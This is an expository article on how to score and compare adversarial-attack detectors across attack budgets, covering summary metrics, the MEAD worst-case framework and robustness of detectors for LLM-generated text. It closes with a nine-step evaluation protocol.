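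The study also tested its simulated attacks at four strengths. At a fixed false-positive rate, detection usually rose or stayed level as attacks got stronger. Blakely checked each of the 11 detectors at five false-positive rates, and detection fell between one strength and a higher one in only 6 of the 55 cases on the real facility and 5 of the 55 on the simulator.

A fixed threshold can miss weak attacks entirely. The simplest alarm in the study goes off when a sensor reading leaves its permitted range, and it never raised a false alarm. Against an attack that pushes readings towards or beyond their limits, it flagged none of the altered readings at the two lowest strengths, 67% at the third and 83% at the highest.

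## How can results from many budgets and attacks be combined?

Testing at a range of attack budgets gives each detector a curve of scores, and two detectors' curves can cross. To name one winner, researchers have to summarize each curve, and different summaries can produce different winners. The summaries differ mainly in how much weight they give each budget, which amounts to an assumption about how often attackers will use it.

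### Six summaries of one sweep

The table gives invented results for two detectors of word-substitution attacks. Each detector uses the same threshold throughout, which flags 5% of clean texts. The figures show the share of successful attacks that each detector catches.

| Words replaced | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 76% |
| 2 | 70% | 72% |
| 4 | 90% | 66% |
| 10 | 96% | 58% |

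The whole curve is the safest summary because it requires no assumptions about attackers. A defender who expects attacks of about four words can look at the row for that size and choose A. The other five summaries are shorter but need more care.

| Summary | A | B | Assumption about attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over the tested budgets | 74% | 68% | A quarter of attacks use each tested budget |
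| Normalised area, 1 to 10 words | 86% | 65% | Every budget in the range is equally common |
| Worst budget | 40% | 58% | All attackers use the budget that the detector handles worst |
| First tested budget with detection below 60% | 1 word | 10 words | Attackers stay below that budget |
| Dominance (better at every budget) | No | No | None |

A has the higher average but B has the better worst case, so a defender needs some idea of which budgets attackers will use to choose between them. B catches more attacks overall once more than 36% of them replace one word, assuming the rest are spread evenly over the other three budgets.

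The plain average also depends on which budgets the researchers tested. The normalised area reduces this problem by joining the points with straight lines and dividing the area under them by the width of the range. *Forgeable Confirmation in Automated Computer Security Testing* (Fujiyama and Shamim, 2026) uses this measure for curves of how often an attacker can forge a security tool's evidence. In the invented example, two-thirds of the range lies between four and ten words, where A is far ahead, so A's lead grows from 6 points with the plain average to 21 with the normalised area. With budgets on a logarithmic scale, the areas would be 78% and 68%.

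Where the sweep ends matters even more. If it stopped at four words, the areas would be 72% and 71%, and if it stopped at two, B would lead by 74% to 55%. Classifiers have a more natural end point because a large enough attack makes them wrong on every input. Scionis and colleagues use this to rank classifiers by area. They express each area as a percentage of the area for an imaginary classifier that is as hard to fool on each image as the best classifier in their collection for that image. They warn that an area does not show whether a defence is stronger against small changes or large ones.

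Comparing detectors at their worst budgets can mislead if the comparison ignores how often the attack works. Suppose that replacing 1, 2, 4 and 10 words fools the model on 10%, 30%, 60% and 90% of texts. Multiplying each rate by the share of successful attacks that a detector misses at that budget gives the share of attempts that both fool the model and escape detection. This share peaks at 9% for A, with two words replaced, and at 38% for B, with ten. A has the better worst case by this measure because attacks seldom work at the budget where it misses the largest share of successful ones.

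A breakdown budget is useful only if detection gets steadily worse as the budget grows. A is below 60% at one word but well above it afterwards, so "breaks down at one word" describes it badly. Fujiyama and Shamim's breakpoint has the same limitation. It is the smallest budget at which the attacker's success rate reaches the midpoint between its lowest and highest values. B's miss rate rises from 24% to 42%, so its breakpoint is four words, the first tested budget with a miss rate of at least 33%.

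Even a detector whose miss rate rose from 1% to 3% would have a breakpoint. Fujiyama and Shamim therefore classify a curve as abrupt or gradual only if its total rise exceeds a noise floor, which is the largest of 0.05, 2/n and 2√(F(1 − F)/n). Here F is the average rate and n is the number of inputs behind each point. B's average miss rate is 32%, so with 100 attacked texts per budget the floor is 0.09, and B's rise of 0.18 is large enough to classify. With 25 texts per budget the floor is 0.19, and the same rise could be noise.

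Dominance is the most convincing result, because the dominant detector scores higher whatever mix of the tested budgets attackers use. Often, as here, neither detector dominates, so the two are left unranked. For classifiers, dominance can also save computation. Scionis and colleagues describe a classifier that was less accurate at every L∞ budget after a search of 4,000 passes through the model per image than a rival was after 12,000. Searching longer against the first classifier could only have widened the gap, because a longer search can only find smaller successful changes. The same reasoning doesn't apply to detectors, because a longer search may also make attacks easier to catch.

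### MEAD: one miss counts as a failure

Results from several attacks at the same budget also need combining. Granese, Picot and colleagues (2022), in *MEAD*, object that researchers usually test a detector on one attack at a time, as if the defender knew which attack was coming. Their framework works in three steps:

1. Put all attacks with the same norm and the same epsilon into one group.
2. Run every attack in the group on each test image, and drop the altered images that do not fool the classifier.
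3. Count a detection only if the detector flags every remaining version of the image. If it misses even one, the image is a false negative.

Clean images count in the usual way. A detector that flags the lowest-scoring attacked version of an image also flags all the others, so the AUC in MEAD is the chance that the lowest-scoring successful attack on a random image scores higher than a random clean image.

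The attacks differ in method and in objective, the quantity they are designed to increase. The usual objective is cross-entropy, which is high when the model gives the correct label a low probability. Granese and colleagues add three others. Kullback–Leibler divergence and Fisher–Rao distance measure how much the predicted probabilities differ from those for the original image. Gini impurity is high when the predicted probability is spread across several labels.

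A toy experiment shows why the attack's objective might matter. A small network was trained to tell apart two overlapping clouds of 300 points each, then attacked with two objectives. Cross-entropy attacks pushed points deep into the other cloud, while Gini attacks left them near the boundary, where the network is least certain. A detector trained on cross-entropy attacks had an accuracy of 71% on those attacks and 62% on Gini attacks. One trained on Gini attacks had an accuracy of 87% on those attacks and 63% on cross-entropy attacks. A detector trained on both had an accuracy of 66.3% on cross-entropy attacks and 79.8% on Gini attacks, lower in each case than the detector trained only on that kind of attack.

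However, the experiment does not isolate the effect of the objective, because the budget changed too. Granese and colleagues used an epsilon of 1.2 for cross-entropy and 5 for Gini to bring the network's accuracy down to 50% in both cases. The test also used at most 360 data points, so each accuracy has a standard error of roughly 2 percentage points or more. The fall of 24 percentage points is therefore much firmer evidence than the fall of 9.

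### Five detectors under MEAD

The main tests used handwritten digits (MNIST) and CIFAR-10 photographs. Three of the five detectors learn from attacked images: NSS, which checks statistical regularities that natural photographs share; the local intrinsic dimensionality detector (LID); and KD-BU, which combines Feinman and colleagues' density estimate with model uncertainty. Granese and colleagues trained all three on a single attack, PGD with an L∞ epsilon of about 0.031. The other two detectors, feature squeezing and MagNet, need only clean images. MagNet trains a network to reconstruct clean images, then flags any image the network reconstructs badly.

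The table gives AUC on CIFAR-10. The L1, L2 and L∞ columns each average over the budgets tested for that norm, and the next column is for an attack that rotates and shifts the image. The average weights these four columns equally.

| Detector | L1 | L2 | L∞ | Rotation | Average | Lowest at any budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSS | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.89 | 0.72 | 0.09 |
| Feature squeezing | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.47 |
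| MagNet | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.43 |
| LID | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.88 | 0.64 | 0.38 |
| KD-BU | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.37 | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.29 |

NSS ranks first among the detectors by average result but last by worst result across budgets. Its lowest AUC, 0.09, is at an L∞ epsilon of 0.125, the only budget whose group includes Square Attack, a random search that does not use the model's internals. Almost every image altered by that attack must have scored below almost every clean one. Granese and colleagues call NSS the most general of the detectors, which is true on average, but an attacker who used Square Attack would usually evade it.

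Which detector has the highest average also depends on how the attacks are grouped. The rotation attack fooled the classifier on only 24% of images, yet it counts for a quarter of the average. Without it, feature squeezing would lead NSS by 0.68 to 0.66.

No detector did well enough on CIFAR-10 to be useful. To catch 95% of the attacks under MEAD's counting rule, NSS had to flag 66% of clean images and KD-BU had to flag 95%. On MNIST, the best AUCs were 0.93 for MagNet and 0.91 for NSS, and both flagged about 30% of clean images at that detection rate. The results for some MNIST budgets come from few images, though. At the smallest L2 budget, for example, the attacks fooled the classifier on at most 4% of digits.

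Combining attacks lowered some detectors' scores far more than others. At the largest L1 budget, LID had an AUC between 0.84 and 0.93 against each objective separately, but only 0.55 when it had to catch all of them. MagNet's combined AUC was at most 0.02 below its AUC against its worst single objective. LID must miss different images for different objectives, while MagNet tends to miss all versions of an image or none. Testing each attack separately would not have revealed this difference.

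For feature squeezing, the combined score was sometimes higher than the score for Gini attacks alone. This can happen because dropping failed attacks leaves each objective with a different set of images.

### Does the score depend on the list of attacks?

A detector that must catch every attack in a group has more chances to fail when the group is larger. If it catches each attack on an image 90% of the time and its misses are independent, it catches all the attacks in a group of four 66% of the time, but all those in a group of 13 only 25% of the time. In Granese and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, the L1 groups have four attacks each and the L∞ groups have 12 or 13. They acknowledge that this makes a miss more likely for L∞ attacks, so the results do not show that L∞ attacks are harder to detect.

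The list of attacks at each budget can distort a comparison across budgets, even within one norm. MagNet's AUC is 0.97 at an L∞ epsilon of 0.25, 0.53 at 0.3125 and 0.98 at 0.5. Only the group at 0.3125 includes the Carlini–Wagner attack, so the drop there may reflect the attack rather than the budget.

One reply is that every worst-case measure tends to get worse as attacks are added. A classifier's accuracy under attack, for example, tends to fall, and few people consider that a reason to test fewer attacks. An attacker needs only one version that works, so a detector that misses one version in 13 has a real weakness.

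The reply depends, however, on the attacker being able to tell which version will get through. In the example, an attacker who picks one of the 13 attacks at random evades the detector 10% of the time, while one who always picks the right attack evades it 75% of the time. Submitting all 13 would produce a burst of alarms that might expose the attacker. MEAD therefore applies to an attacker who chooses well from a fixed list, through knowledge or luck, and the average over attacks applies to one who chooses without information. Papers should report both, use the same list of attacks at every budget, and give the result for each attack so that others can recompute the scores when the list grows.

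### A sweep over replaced words

*Robust Detection of LLM-Generated Text under Contamination* (Li, Chakraborty and Tewari, 2026) applies a budget sweep to a different task. Its detectors are meant to distinguish text written by a language model from text written by people, and the edits are meant to hide machine authorship rather than make a classifier give a wrong label. The scores therefore can't be used to judge the detectors in MEAD, but the same questions about summaries arise.

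Three language models continued the openings of news articles, encyclopedia passages and stories, giving nine settings. Li and colleagues replaced between 5% and 50% of each continuation with passages from the human original. They either inserted passages at random places or put the passages least probable under the model at the end. Each setting had 2,000 source texts for testing and 500 separate human texts for choosing thresholds, with target false positive rates of 5% and 1%. Each threshold stayed the same for every share of replaced words.

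The table shows the share of machine texts that seven detectors caught at the 5% target, averaged over the nine settings.

| Detector | What it measures | No replacement | 20% replaced, random places | 20% replaced, at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | Surprise, relative to what one model expects of another | 92.0% | 58.8% | 65.3% |
| Entropy gap | Surprise minus expected surprise | 91.6% | 61.5% | 71.3% |
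| LRR | Ratio of surprise to log rank | 71.2% | 22.3% | 30.0% |
| Rank | Average place of each word in the model's list of guesses | 70.7% | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| Log rank | Average logarithm of that place | 67.0% | 12.1% | 24.8% |
| Log likelihood | Average log-probability of each word | 62.6% | 9.2% | 21.0% |
| Entropy | The model's average uncertainty | 23.4% | 21.3% | 18.4% |

The rank detector performs near the middle of the group on unedited text but catches almost nothing once human words replace a fifth of the text. A single word ranked 10,000th adds 50 to the average rank of a 200-word text, so a few unusual words can outweigh the rest. To prevent this, Li and colleagues limit how much any one word can contribute, which they call clipping. When 20% of the words were replaced at random positions, clipping raised the rank detector's detection rate from 0.1% to 21.5% and that of Binoculars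 from 58.8% to 85.7%.

Each sweep is summarised by its normalised area from 0% to 50% replacement. For Binoculars, clipping increased the area in all nine settings. But the area can hide a large loss. For news articles continued by one of the models, Granite 8B, clipping raised the rank detector's area at the 1% target by only 0.7 points when text was replaced at random places and 2.9 points when it was replaced at the end, while the detection rate on unedited text fell from 99.6% to 51.3%. Unedited text has only 5% of the weight in this area, so small gains elsewhere outweighed the loss. A university that expects most cheating students to submit unedited text would much prefer the unclipped version.

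The false-positive rates on the test texts also differed from their targets, ranging from 2.9% to 8.5% for the 5% target and from 0% to 2.5% for the 1% target, which affects some comparisons. For encyclopedia passages continued by Qwen 32B, clipping raised Binoculars' detection rate on unedited text from 55.1% to 64.7%, but its false-positive rate also rose from 2.9% to 6.7%. Part of the gain may therefore come from a looser threshold.

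In a second study, Li and colleagues used a public collection of texts with eleven kinds of edits and sorted them by the share of the text changed. Binoculars caught 74% of texts with up to 5% changed, 83% with 5–10%, 61% with 10–20% and 58% with 20–50%. The kinds of edits can differ between intervals, so the rise from 74% to 83% does not show that slightly heavier editing makes detection easier.

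### Attackers who take the detector into account

Most of these sweeps use attacks that ignore the detector. An attacker who accounts for it can use any of the same attacks and can also search for changes that keep the detector's score low. The detection rate in such a sweep is therefore at best an upper limit on what a defender can expect against that attacker at the same budget. This limitation applies to every summary of the sweep, including MEAD's worst case. A detector that leads at every budget in the sweep could still be easier to evade than another detector.

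Granese and colleagues say their framework assumes that attackers do not know the detection method. A follow-up paper, *A Minimax Approach Against Multi-Armed Adversarial Attacks Detection* (2023), presents this lack of knowledge as part of the threat, since running several standard attacks takes much less knowledge than tailoring one to a defence. That is a good reason to test against standard attacks first, but tailored attacks are still necessary, as became clear when others circumvented the noise-based detector of Roth and colleagues.

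*Optimal Zero-Shot Detector for Multi-Armed Attacks* (2024) also includes attackers who target the classifier and either one detector at a time or all of them at once. Its method combines several detectors, and the paper argues that to defeat it an attacker would need complete access to all of them and current knowledge of which ones are in use. Combining detectors probably makes an attack more work. But a defence that depends on keeping its parts secret can fail if they become known, so a test should also cover an attacker who knows them all.

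### A protocol for comparing two detectors

The following steps avoid most of the problems with single scores and single budgets.

1. **Choose the budgets and attacks first.** Include the budget that attackers will most likely use, at least one smaller and at least one larger. Run the same list of attacks at each.
2. **Split the data by source.** Use separate inputs for tuning, for setting thresholds and for testing. Keep an original and all its altered versions in the same part, as Li and colleagues do.
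3. **Freeze the thresholds.** Set each detector's threshold on clean inputs for a stated false-positive rate, such as 1%, and use it for every attack and budget. Report the rate that each detector reaches on the clean test inputs.
4. **Attack the same inputs at every budget.** Report the fooling rate, and give separate detection rates for successful and failed attacks.
5. **Print the whole curve.** Add the share of attempts that fool the model and escape detection. If one detector leads at every budget, say so. Otherwise, give the worst budget and an average with stated weights.
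6. **Fix the attacked share.** Calculate precision and F1 for the same share at every budget, for instance 50%, and again for the share expected in use.
7. **Treat best F1 as a secondary figure.** Print the threshold and the false-positive rate next to it.
8. **Give error bars for the difference between detectors.** Draw the source inputs again at random, with replacement, and recalculate both detectors' results on the same draw. Li and colleagues repeat this 2,000 times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the differences.
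9. **Test an attacker who knows the detector.** Report this result separately, at the same budgets and with the same frozen thresholds.

Comparing both detectors on the same draws matters because only the inputs on which they disagree affect the difference between them. Suppose each catches about 80% of 500 successful attacks, including 35 that only the first catches and 25 that only the second catches. Their detection rates differ by 2 percentage points, with a standard error of about 1.5. Treating the two results as independent would raise the standard error to about 2.5.

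The intervals in Li and colleagues' study treat the thresholds as fixed, so they omit the uncertainty from setting thresholds with only 500 texts. Resampling the calibration texts as well would include it. Each interval also covers only one comparison. With four budgets and independent errors, two equally good detectors would appear to differ at one or more budgets about 19% of the time, so a crossing that depends on a single budget needs a second test on new inputs.
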